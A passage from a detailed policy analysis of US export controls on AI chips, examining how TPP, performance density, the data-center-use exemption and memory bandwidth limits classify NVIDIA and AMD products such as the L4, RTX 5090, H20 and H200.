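The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same die, but the L4 runs at a much lower clock speed to save power. The RTX 4070 Ti therefore has a higher TPP and a higher performance density, so any density threshold low enough to cover the L4 also covers the RTX 4070 Ti. Tom's Hardware overlooks the difference in clock speed and gives both cards the same TPP.

The other chips show the same problem. The last column gives the category based on TPP and density alone, without considering what the chip is for.

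| Chip | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Category by numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 750 mm² | 8.9 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 608.5 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 2,566 | 294.5 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,936 | 294.5 mm² | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40S | 5,864 | 608.5 mm² | 9.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | None |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
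| H200 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

All three gaming cards fall in the stricter category, and the only chip outside it is the H20, a data center chip. Tom's Hardware also lists a density of 2.9 for the H20, which supports the assumption that its die is the same size as the H100's.

The RTX 4070 Ti is free of these controls only because BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. The RTX 4090D and 5090D, at densities of 7.7 and 6.3, depend on the same exemption. BIS evidently expected this, since it says the exemption is meant to keep the new thresholds from covering a growing number of chips that aren't for data centers.

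Raising the threshold would not cleanly separate gaming cards from AI chips. A threshold of 9.3 would cover the L40S, H100 and H200 and exclude the three gaming cards, but it would also cover the RTX 5080, a cheaper gaming card than the RTX 5090. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 on a 378 mm² die, for a density of 9.5, about 1 percent below the L40S's. The threshold would also miss AMD's MI300X, an AI chip with a TPP of nearly 21,000, a third higher than the H100's. AMD spreads the chip's circuits over about 2,400 mm² of non-planar silicon, much of it cache and connections, so its density is only about 8.7, the same as an RTX 4090's.

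### What density measures

CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. More advanced designs and manufacturing processes let a chip do more arithmetic per unit of area, which usually saves energy and makes training cheaper.

The manufacturing process alone can make a large difference to performance density. The RTX 3090, NVIDIA's top gaming card in 2020, has a density of 3.6. The RTX 4090's is 2.4 times as high, although its matrix units do no more multiplications per clock cycle in dense FP16 or 8-bit integer math. A newer process let NVIDIA fit 1.6 times as many blocks into each square millimeter and run them 1.5 times as fast. Gamers benefit from both changes, so a company that makes better gaming cards will usually raise their density too.

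Matrix units account for the rest. NVIDIA's H100 and RTX 4090 use the same family of manufacturing processes, but each block of the H100 does four times as many matrix multiplications per clock cycle. Its blocks are larger and its clock is slower, so its density is only 2.2 times as high. This part of the score is related to AI, but the score combines it with the age of the manufacturing process. The RTX 4060, a gaming card that cost $299 in 2023, has a density of 6.1, slightly above that of the A100.

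Performance density isn't a reliable guide to energy efficiency. The L4 does about 3.4 trillion FP8 operations per second for each watt of its power limit, compared with about 1.1 trillion for the RTX 4070 Ti. The L4 runs more slowly, which makes it three times as efficient but also gives it a lower density. Efficiency matters to someone who runs thousands of chips around the clock, so for them density ranks these two chips in the wrong order.

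### Larger dies and idle silicon

A designer can lower a chip's performance density by reducing its speed or enlarging its die. A data center chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 falls outside both categories only if its density is below 3.2. That requires more than 500 mm² of silicon at the bottom of the range and nearly 750 mm² at the top. Once TPP reaches 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6 and the required area rises to more than 1,500 mm². Chipmaking machines can print a single die of at most about 858 mm², so the designer would need at least two dies. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold.

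To get below a performance density of 3.2, the L4 would need a 605 mm² die, about twice its present size. A standard silicon wafer fits about 200 dies of the present size or 90 of the larger size. If the wafer costs $17,000, the cost per die rises from about $85 to $190, before counting defective dies. Defects wouldn't add much, because a flaw in the added, unused silicon does no harm. An extra $105 or so is tolerable on a card that sells for over $2,000. If factories are short of capacity, the lost output could be a bigger problem than the added cost, since each wafer would yield fewer than half as many chips.

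NVIDIA did something similar with the L20, which has almost the same TPP as the L4 but uses the die of the RTX 4090. NVIDIA cut the L20's shader rate by about a third and its matrix rate by two thirds relative to the L40S, which has the same die. The L2, also for China, keeps the L4's die and has a TPP just below 1,600. The L20 and L2 figures, except the die areas, come from Tom's Hardware.

| | L4 | L20 | L2 |
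|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 294.5 mm² | 608.5 mm² | 294.5 mm² |
| TPP | 1,936 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Performance density | 6.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 300 GB/s | 864 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Category | 3A090.a | None | None |

The L20 matches the L4's arithmetic speed to within about 1 percent and has twice the memory and nearly three times the bandwidth. It is the better chip for most AI work, yet it is outside the controls while the L4 is in the strictest category. The L20 is less efficient, however, drawing up to 275 watts.

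Designers can fill the added area with cache, which counts toward die area and reduces how often the chip has to wait for its main memory. Faster memory connections and links also take up die area without adding to TPP, so the rule encourages designers to improve the parts of a chip that it doesn't measure. Researchers at Princeton have modeled how well such compliant designs could run language models.

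The rules for chip factories, by contrast, favor smaller dies. A factory can overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the factory estimate this count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, so a larger die raises the estimate even if part of it is blank. At the transistor density of the L4's die, a 500 mm² die would hold about 61 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which is still far too low for a die of that size.

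A factory can instead count the transistors in the design file, which excludes blank silicon but includes extra cache. Otherwise, enlarging the die works mainly for designers whose own attestation the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts, such as NVIDIA. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) further reduces the ways that designers in countries that need a license for advanced chips can overcome the presumption.

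### Catching small accelerators

The case for density rests on chips like the L4, which a TPP threshold of 4,800 would miss. Eight L4s have about the same 16-bit matrix rate as one H100, 968 trillion operations per second against 990, and a lower combined power limit, 576 watts against 700. BIS was therefore right that small chips can together match a restricted one in arithmetic speed. They are a much poorer substitute in a large training run, because L4s can exchange data with each other only over PCIe.

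The density limit also makes it more expensive to replace an H100 with compliant chips. Matching its TPP with unrestricted chips of density below 3.2 takes almost 5,000 mm² of silicon, six times the area of the H100's die, spread over at least seven chips. Seven dies the size of the H20's cost about $1,900 at the same wafer price, again ignoring defects. That is little compared with the $25,000 or more that an H100 has typically sold for, but each of the seven chips also needs memory, packaging, electricity and a place in a server.

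BIS could have restricted the L4 more simply by setting the TPP threshold at 1,600 for all data center chips and leaving density out. That rule would also have restricted the H20, the L20, and old chips such as the V100, though including the old chips seems a minor drawback. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 would still have been exempt under the existing exemption. The gain would have been limited because designers could have responded with more chips like the L2, and a buyer would have needed ten unrestricted chips instead of seven to match an H100's TPP.

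Some newer rules don't use performance density. Under the January 2026 policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the H200 can qualify for case-by-case review even though its density is more than three times the 5.92 threshold. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a data center's total TPP, so there is no need to measure chip area. It makes no difference to the total whether the operator reaches it with one large chip or ten small ones.

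## The "designed or marketed for data centers" test

Note 2 to 3A090 exempts the RTX 4070 Ti. It excludes items that "are not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. This is the wording in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026.

A data center chip faces thresholds that start at a TPP of 1,600. For other chips, the only threshold is 4,800, and density doesn't matter. A gaming card above 4,800 falls under 3A090.a, but because it isn't designed or marketed for data centers, the exporter may be able to use a license exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual license.

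### Which cards depend on it

NVIDIA's 2025 range of gaming cards would look very different to an exporter without Note 2:

| Card | TPP | Performance density | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 8.4 | Below every threshold |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 7.5 | Exempt under Note 2 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 7.4 | Exempt under Note 2 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | Exempt under Note 2 |
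| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Controlled, but a license exception is available |

The RTX 5060 Ti and the cheaper cards in the range have a TPP below 1,600, so they don't need the exemption. The RTX 5070, which cost $549 at launch, does need it. Without Note 2, it would be in the same category as the H100, which has eight times its TPP.

The exemption doesn't depend on any physical difference between the two kinds of chip. The RTX 4070 Ti gaming card and the L4 data center card use the same die design. The gaming card is faster and has a higher performance density, but only the L4 needs a license for China. The larger AD102 die is used in at least six products, including two workstation cards that NVIDIA makes for desktop computers used by engineers, designers and film studios. The last column assumes that BIS doesn't count workstation cards as data center products.

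| AD102 product | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | Data centers | 5,864 | 9.6 | License |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | 5,828 | 9.6 | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090D | Games | 4,707 | 7.7 | Neither |
| RTX 5880 Ada | Workstations | 4,434 | 7.3 | Neither |
| L20 | Data centers | 1,912 | 3.1 | Neither |

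The L40S and the RTX 6000 Ada are nearly the same product. Both have 142 active streaming multiprocessors and 48 gigabytes of memory, and their TPPs differ by less than 1 percent. The RTX 5880 Ada and the L20 are both outside 3A090, but the RTX 5880 Ada has more than twice the L20's TPP because NVIDIA had to build the L20 to the stricter thresholds for data center chips.

### Selling a card above the threshold

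BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in October 2023. In a memo to the White House budget office, *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, BIS official Albanese (2023) described the exception as meant for "less powerful" chips. Exporters would notify BIS before selling to China or Macau so officials could evaluate the security risk.

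In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the NAC exception in two. NAC now covers sales to Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, wherever the buyer is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam could at first buy an RTX 4090 without notice to BIS, but it now counts as a Chinese buyer. The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers other destinations and requires no notice.

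Under the NAC procedure in force in December 2025, the exporter needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and value that the exporter estimated. By the end of the 25 days, BIS either confirms that the exporter can use the exception or requires a license application. The 25-day period pauses if the government runs out of appropriated funds.

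NAC and ACA don't apply if another part of the regulations requires a license, with a narrow exception for some foreign subsidiaries. Those other parts include the restrictions on blacklisted companies and military users, and the sanctions on countries such as Russia.

The notice now requires more information. In November 2024, according to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, an exporter had to supply the product's TPP, its performance density, and a datasheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. By December 2025, BIS also asked for the memory bandwidth and a list of the buyer's approvals from the past 12 months. If the cards were going into a computing cluster, the exporter had to report the cluster's total TPP and whether outsiders would use it, for example through a cloud service. Datasheets don't cover the buyer's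 plans, and BIS seems to have decided that it needed more than the seller's description of the product for cards this powerful.

NAC is a poor fit for selling cards to gamers. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits each notice to six items and one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. Gaming cards normally reach buyers through distributors and shops. The exception suits companies that order cards for their own use, and such companies are also the most likely to want them for AI. This is probably one reason NVIDIA designed the RTX 4090D and 5090D for China instead of selling the original cards there under NAC.

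License rules for countries other than China have changed several times. Since January 2025, the rules have required a license to export 3A090.a chips to any country, but BIS chose not to enforce part of that requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this non-enforcement never covered companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS restored the earlier requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Under the December 2025 text of ACA, an RTX 5090 could be exported to any of those five countries without a license or notice, but an L40S could not.

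The distinction has mattered somewhat less for sales to China since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced case-by-case review for chips below certain TPP and bandwidth limits. The L40S is far below both the TPP limit and the bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a license to sell it there, but BIS no longer starts from a presumption of denial if they meet further conditions.

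### Who decides what a card is for

In the control list, BIS puts quotation marks around terms it defines, such as 'total processing performance'. Note 2 uses "designed", "marketed" and "datacenters" without quotation marks, so an exporter has to guess how many servers make a data center and how much advertising counts as marketing a product for data centers.

It's also unclear whose marketing counts. NVIDIA sells chips to other companies, which build many of the gaming cards on the market, and server makers can advertise machines that contain these cards. BIS specifies that a chip's speed is the highest rate its manufacturer claims, but Note 2 has no similar rule for marketing. A gaming card's status could therefore be disputed if NVIDIA advertises it only for games but a server company advertises it for AI.

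On the natural reading of Note 2, a chip loses the exemption if its maker either designed or marketed it for data centers. The most obvious objection to this test is that the seller controls the evidence, since a chipmaker can quickly remove the word "server" from a brochure. But that wouldn't preserve the exemption for a chip designed for data centers, and the design is harder to disguise. The L4 and L40S have no fans of their own and rely on the airflow in a server. The RTX 4090 has large fans and takes up about three slots, so it doesn't fit in many servers.

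But a cooler is cheap to change. Some Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards also change the cards' form to suit data centers, according to news reports cited by IAPS. If a workshop can do this one card at a time, a manufacturer could make the opposite change more cheaply by fitting fans to a data center chip.

At the chip factory, the presumption in BIS's 2025 rule also covers a chip's purpose, and a customer's assurance about the end use isn't enough to overcome it. This makes sense because a newly made AD102 die could go into an RTX 4090D or an L40S, and its purpose becomes visible only when someone puts it on a board.

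### Gaming cards in servers

An exempt card stays exempt when a buyer puts it in a server, because Note 2 classifies the product. Under Note 4, a chip that is exempt under Note 2 doesn't bring a computer containing it under the controls either. This is reasonable for gaming laptops, but read literally, Note 4 also applies to a server with eight RTX 4090Ds, whose combined TPP of about 37,700 is higher than that of two H100s.

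Sales to blacklisted buyers and for certain uses, such as supercomputers, can still require a license. But exporters don't have to notify BIS before selling cards with a total processing performance below 4,800, so officials have fewer chances to discover that a buyer of several thousand gaming cards has falsely claimed to run a chain of internet cafés.

NVIDIA's license for its GeForce driver is stricter than the export rule on data center use. Since December 2017, the driver has been "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. NVIDIA said at the time that it didn't intend to stop researchers from using the cards below data center scale. The restriction applies to the driver, but a card is of little use without one.

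The license is a weak barrier to AI training in China. It is a private contract, so NVIDIA has to discover a breach and sue, and it can't easily see which cards are in which building. IAPS lists the loss of warranty and support, along with the cards' software and physical form, as practical obstacles to using gaming cards in data centers, but considers them all manageable with substantial engineering effort. It recommends that manufacturers void the warranty and refuse support when they suspect such use in countries of concern. The license is more useful as evidence under Note 2, because it helps NVIDIA argue that it doesn't market GeForce cards for data centers.

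### Workstation cards

In its guidance on NAC, BIS asks for documents showing whether the product is for "datacenter or consumer use", but workstation cards fit neither category. Note 2 mentions only data centers, so a professional card that costs several thousand dollars is treated the same as a gaming card, as long as its maker doesn't design or market it for data centers.

That can be a matter of cooling and a product name. NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell uses the same die as the RTX 5090, with more working blocks and 96 gigabytes of memory. The company sells a Server Edition without fans and a Workstation Edition with them. The Workstation Edition has an advertised rate of 4,000 AI TOPS, again a sparse FP4 figure, so its TPP is

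4,000 / 2 × 4 = 8,000

Selling the Server Edition to China requires a license, while the Workstation Edition appears to qualify for NAC. NVIDIA also makes a lower-power workstation version so that four cards fit in one desktop computer. Together, the four cards have a TPP of about 28,000, 1.8 times that of an H100.

An earlier product, the A800 40GB Active, is harder to classify. NVIDIA took the die and HBM of the A100, a data center chip, added a fan and sold the card for workstations. NVIDIA clearly designed the die for data centers, but the finished card is arguably a workstation product. The classification depends on whether "item" in Note 2 means the chip or the finished card. The AD102 products suggest that it must mean the finished card, since otherwise the L40S would make every RTX 4090D a data center product.

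The classification can double the speed that NVIDIA may sell. On the 750 mm² die of the RTX Pro 6000, a data center chip stays outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,400, because at that point its density also reaches the limit of 3.2:

2,400 / 750 = 3.2

A workstation card with the same die can go up to 4,800. In July 2025 NVIDIA announced an RTX Pro card for China, which press reports identified as the RTX Pro 6000D. NVIDIA called the card fully compliant and recommended it for smart factories and logistics. According to the Financial Times that September, Chinese technology companies had planned to order tens of thousands before China's internet regulator told them to stop. They had already started testing the card with server suppliers, so these buyers, at least, intended to use it in servers.

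### The case for keeping the test

IAPS advises keeping the distinction between data center and non-data center chips until a robust technical definition exists. NVIDIA's products for China support this advice, because the company could build the H20 and the RTX 4090D to fall just under the TPP thresholds. A test based on a chip's purpose gives designers no exact figure to aim for, and officials can apply it to products that nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule.

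The test also works partly because sellers have wanted to keep the two markets separate. Data center chips are so much more expensive that NVIDIA earns less whenever a large customer buys gaming cards instead. It added the data center clause to its driver license almost five years before the first chip controls, which suggests it had commercial reasons. A company that wanted to pass off a data center chip as a consumer product would also have to give up advertising and supporting it for servers, and many corporate customers won't buy without support.

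This argument is much weaker in China, the market that the rule is mainly about. If NVIDIA can't sell its best data center chips there, a gaming card bought for AI doesn't replace a more profitable sale. IAPS similarly argues that manufacturers have generally had reasons to make consumer cards worse at large AI workloads, but that this could reverse if those cards became their only way into the Chinese AI market. BIS may restore some of the old incentive if it grants enough case-by-case licenses for chips such as the H200.

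IAPS wants BIS to change the test by denying license exceptions to blacklisted companies and their close partners, and for any future consumer card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. The current text already excludes sales that need a license because the buyer is on the blacklist. The proposal for future cards would let officials judge capability without publishing a threshold, but only for cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, because the others don't need an exception. IAPS also asks manufacturers to make consumer and data center chips more distinct, which would make a technical definition easier to write.

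In question 6 of its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public to suggest refinements to the parameters by December 18, 2023. Nearly three years later, Note 2 still included the "designed or marketed for data centers" test.

### Definitions in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply this test without mentioning it. The bill would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. As introduced, it defines those chips mainly by their entries in the export control list, including 3A090, so Note 2 also applies. The bill would therefore cover an RTX 5090 but not an RTX 5080. License exceptions wouldn't take the RTX 5090 out of the bill, because they remove the need for a license without changing the card's classification, so even a card sold to a gamer in Germany could have to include location verification.

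The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in countries such as China. It included a policy of denying export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or above. Without a test of whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centers, that threshold would cover the RTX 4090 and 5090 but not the L4 or the H20. The Senate attached the act to its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

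## Memory capacity and bandwidth

A TPP threshold of 4,800 does not cover the H20 because that chip's strength is its memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. A rule could instead limit memory capacity or bandwidth.

### How much memory training takes

Ordinary mixed-precision training combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. With Adam, a common method of updating weights, it needs about 16 bytes for each weight, or parameter:

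| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| The gradient, which shows how to change the weight to reduce the error | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| A running average of recent gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The 32-bit copy is necessary because a single update is often so small that it would be lost to rounding in a 16-bit weight. Adam uses the two averages to smooth out noise and to choose a step size for each weight.

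An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so it has room for about two billion parameters:

32 billion bytes / 16 = 2 billion

Even that is too many in practice, because it leaves no space for activations, the intermediate results of each layer that the software keeps to calculate the gradients. The software can discard most of them and recalculate them later, but this requires about a third more arithmetic.

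By the same calculation, an H100 can hold five billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s or 88 RTX 5090s.

Someone with a single card can instead move data to the computer's ordinary memory. A model with seven billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes for training. The 16-bit weights and gradients take up 28 gigabytes and just fit on an RTX 5090, while the other 84 gigabytes stay in ordinary memory, and the computer's main processor updates the weights. At each step the card sends out 14 gigabytes of gradients and receives 14 gigabytes of new weights, which takes about 0.4 seconds over PCIe. If a step covers 32,000 tokens, the card's arithmetic takes more than six seconds, so the transfers add little time, though the main processor's work adds more. A small memory makes training slower and more complicated but doesn't prevent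 it.

Running a finished model takes much less memory than training one. At two bytes per weight, 32 gigabytes can hold 16 billion weights, or 64 billion at four bits per weight. The chip also needs memory for each conversation, where it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or nearly 11 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. A company that serves many users at once can therefore fill a large memory even with a moderately sized model.

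### Operations per byte

Whether a chip's arithmetic or its bandwidth holds it back depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a balance point, where both take the same time:

balance point = peak arithmetic rate / memory bandwidth

Below this intensity the chip waits for its memory, and above it the memory waits for the chip. With the 16-bit matrix rates for 32-bit sums, the results are:

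RTX 5090: 210 trillion / 1.792 trillion ≈ 117 operations per byte

H20: 148 trillion / 4 trillion = 37

H100: 990 trillion / 3.35 trillion ≈ 296

The RTX 5090's balance point doubles to about 234 if it keeps its sums in 16 bits.

To generate one token, the chip reads every weight from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with it. For two-byte weights, that is an intensity of one operation per byte. An H100 could do almost 300 times as much arithmetic in the time it takes to read the weights, so its matrix units are idle nearly all the time and memory bandwidth sets the maximum speed. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in FP16. An RTX 5090 can read that 128 times a second, so it can generate at most 128 tokens per second. The maximum is 239 for an H100 and 286 for an H20.

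Serving several users together raises the intensity, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. The H20 reaches its balance point with 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 needs 296. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip can't share between users, so long conversations keep the intensity low even when the chip handles many of them.

Training has a much higher intensity because the software processes thousands of tokens together, so the work becomes multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and in 16 bits the chip has to move at least 6n² bytes for the two inputs and the result. The intensity is therefore up to n/3. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that is 1,365 operations per byte, far above the balance point of any of the eight chips. Some steps, such as updating the weights, have a low intensity, but with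 large batches they take a small part of the time.

The division between training models and running them (inference) has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and the software adjusts the model's weights to favor the successful ones, so much of the training consists of generating text. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used this argument in early 2025 to support controls on chips that are mainly good at inference. It added that developers also use such chips to generate training data, and that models can give better answers if they spend more computation on reasoning.

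### The H20

The H20 has less than half of the RTX 4090's TPP, but four times its memory and about four times its bandwidth.

A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 takes up 70 gigabytes. One H20 can hold it, with 26 gigabytes left for conversations, and generate up to 57 tokens per second for a single user. It would take four RTX 4090s to hold the same model with space to spare. Together, the four cards have nine times the H20's TPP, but if each handled a quarter of the layers, they would have to work one after another and could generate at most 14 tokens per second for a single user.

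IFP calculated that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. This advantage almost exactly matches the difference in their bandwidths, so it applies only while bandwidth is the bottleneck. If conversation caches are ignored, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests and is more than twice as fast at 100. The H20 is also slow at training and at reading long prompts, because both involve processing many tokens together.

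Chinese companies still wanted the H20. According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of them for more than $16 billion, or around $12,000 each, when China already had roughly a million. The lack of alternatives explains part of this demand. IFP cites an estimate that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei couldn't make enough of them. But the buyers could also have bought gaming cards such as the RTX 4090D, which has twice the H20's TPP, so they evidently valued something about the H20 that TPP doesn't measure.

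### The April 2025 limits

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also applied to AMD's MI308.

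NVIDIA's filing gives no figures. The specific limits come from a message that Intel sent to its Chinese clients, which the Financial Times reported and Reuters summarized. According to TrendForce (2025) and investingLive, both of which relay the Reuters summary, a chip needed a license if it reached any of these:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s |
| Input and output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s |
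| The two combined | 1,700 GB/s |

The two accounts share one original source, so they don't confirm each other. The products NVIDIA later designed for China are better evidence, because their memory bandwidth stays just under 1,400 gigabytes per second. The figures are also consistent with the form of NVIDIA's filing, since both include a limit on memory and link bandwidth combined. Without the combined limit, a chip could have had 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and another 1,099 on its links.

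The H20 far exceeds the memory limit and the combined limit. It is under the limit for links, since its NVLink and PCIe bandwidth totals about 1,030 gigabytes per second. Among the other seven chips, the RTX 5090, H100 and H200 reach at least one limit, while the L4 and L40S are well under all three. The bandwidth measure the government added therefore covered the fastest gaming card as well as the H20.

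The limits led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended on April 27, when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips (NVIDIA, 2025). In July the Trump administration signaled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce, Fortune reported. Verdict describes an agreement for NVIDIA and AMD to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. The H20 still needed a license, and officials approved only limited quantities, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). By then Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic ones.

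### Two products just under the limit

NVIDIA's RTX 5090D had lower matrix performance than the RTX 5090 but the same memory bandwidth, 1,792 gigabytes per second. In August 2025 NVIDIA introduced the RTX 5090D V2, with 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* attributes the reductions in memory capacity and bandwidth to the export rules.

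The arithmetic supports this. The RTX 5090 has 16 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, and each chip connects through 32 wires that carry 28 billion bits per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

16 chips: 16 × 32 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 GB/s

13 chips: 13 × 32 × 28 / 8 = 1,456 GB/s

12 chips: 12 × 32 × 28 / 8 = 1,344 GB/s

NVIDIA used twelve memory chips, the most that stay under the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second at this speed. Adding 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe gives 1,472, which is also under the combined limit. NVIDIA left the number of shaders, the clock speed and the $2,299 price unchanged, so it is hard to see a reason for the cut other than the limits.

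The Chinese site Expreview found the V2 within 1 to 2 percent of the earlier card in games, but up to 25 percent slower in AI and professional work, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China*. The 25 percent figure equals the cut in bandwidth, as one would expect for generating text. Games reuse much of their data within a short time, so the cache on the die can supply a good part of it, but a language model's weights are much too large to fit there.

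The advantage of a bandwidth limit of this kind over a TPP limit is that NVIDIA could meet it on a gaming card by removing something that matters more for AI than for games. The loss may not be permanent, since the V2's circuit board has empty places for the four missing chips. A workshop that filled them would also need firmware that switches the connections back on, but NVIDIA can block such modified firmware by requiring signed firmware.

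The second product was a data center card with GDDR, the RTX6000D. Its bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report carried in Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Developing New China-Exclusive AI Chip More Powerful Than H20*. The related RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition has 1,597, according to an NVIDIA datasheet that Akamai hosts. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a card with four fewer memory chips than the full version, which means 28 instead of 32:

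1,597 × 28 / 32 ≈ 1,397

The card is about 0.1 percent under the limit. The reported limits don't cover memory capacity, so it has 84 gigabytes, more than an H100.

Staying under the bandwidth limit made bandwidth more expensive for NVIDIA's customers. The RTX6000D has about a third of the H20's bandwidth, and 3DTested gives its price as 50,000 yuan (around $7,000), or about $5.00 for each gigabyte per second, compared with roughly $3.10 for the H20. A buyer who mainly wanted to generate text would have paid about 60 percent more for the same bandwidth, before counting the extra servers and electricity. By comparison, the RTX 4090D has only a ninth less arithmetic performance than the RTX 4090 to satisfy the TPP threshold.

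### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule on license reviews, by contrast, uses bandwidth to identify chips eligible for more lenient treatment. To receive case-by-case review, a chip must have a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a TPP below 21,000. HBM and GDDR are both types of DRAM.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines memory bandwidth as the total between the chip and all its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package, so HBM and GDDR count equally. Memory that the chip reaches over a link doesn't count if the exporter has already included that link in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so in principle a designer could move some memory behind a link to stay under 6,500 GB/s. This would make little sense with present hardware, because the H100's links are less than a third as fast as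 its memory.

BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below the limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). The MI325X has a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s and a TPP just under 21,000, so BIS probably chose both limits to fit that chip.

In many cases the TPP limit alone determines whether a chip qualifies for the lenient review. According to the estimates in IFP's second report, the B30A, a chip that NVIDIA reportedly planned for China, would have met the bandwidth limit with 4,000 gigabytes per second but exceeded the TPP limit with about 30,000. The bandwidth limit matters for chips like the H20, which have modest processing power and very fast memory. Without it, NVIDIA could have built a chip with a TPP of 20,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second that still qualified.

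An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, its memory and link bandwidth, and the capacity of any memory in the chip's package. This is stricter than 3A090, which relies on the manufacturer's claims. The capacity must match the application, but the rule sets no maximum.

The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the total TPP of its exports to China can't exceed half the total TPP of the units American customers have received. Read literally, these conditions seem to exclude the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China and didn't sell widely in the United States, even though the much faster H200 qualifies.

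The policy led to some sales, but they have stopped for now. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but she didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Chinese policy may be part of the reason. In January, the law firm Covington (2026) noted that China's government had reportedly told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions.

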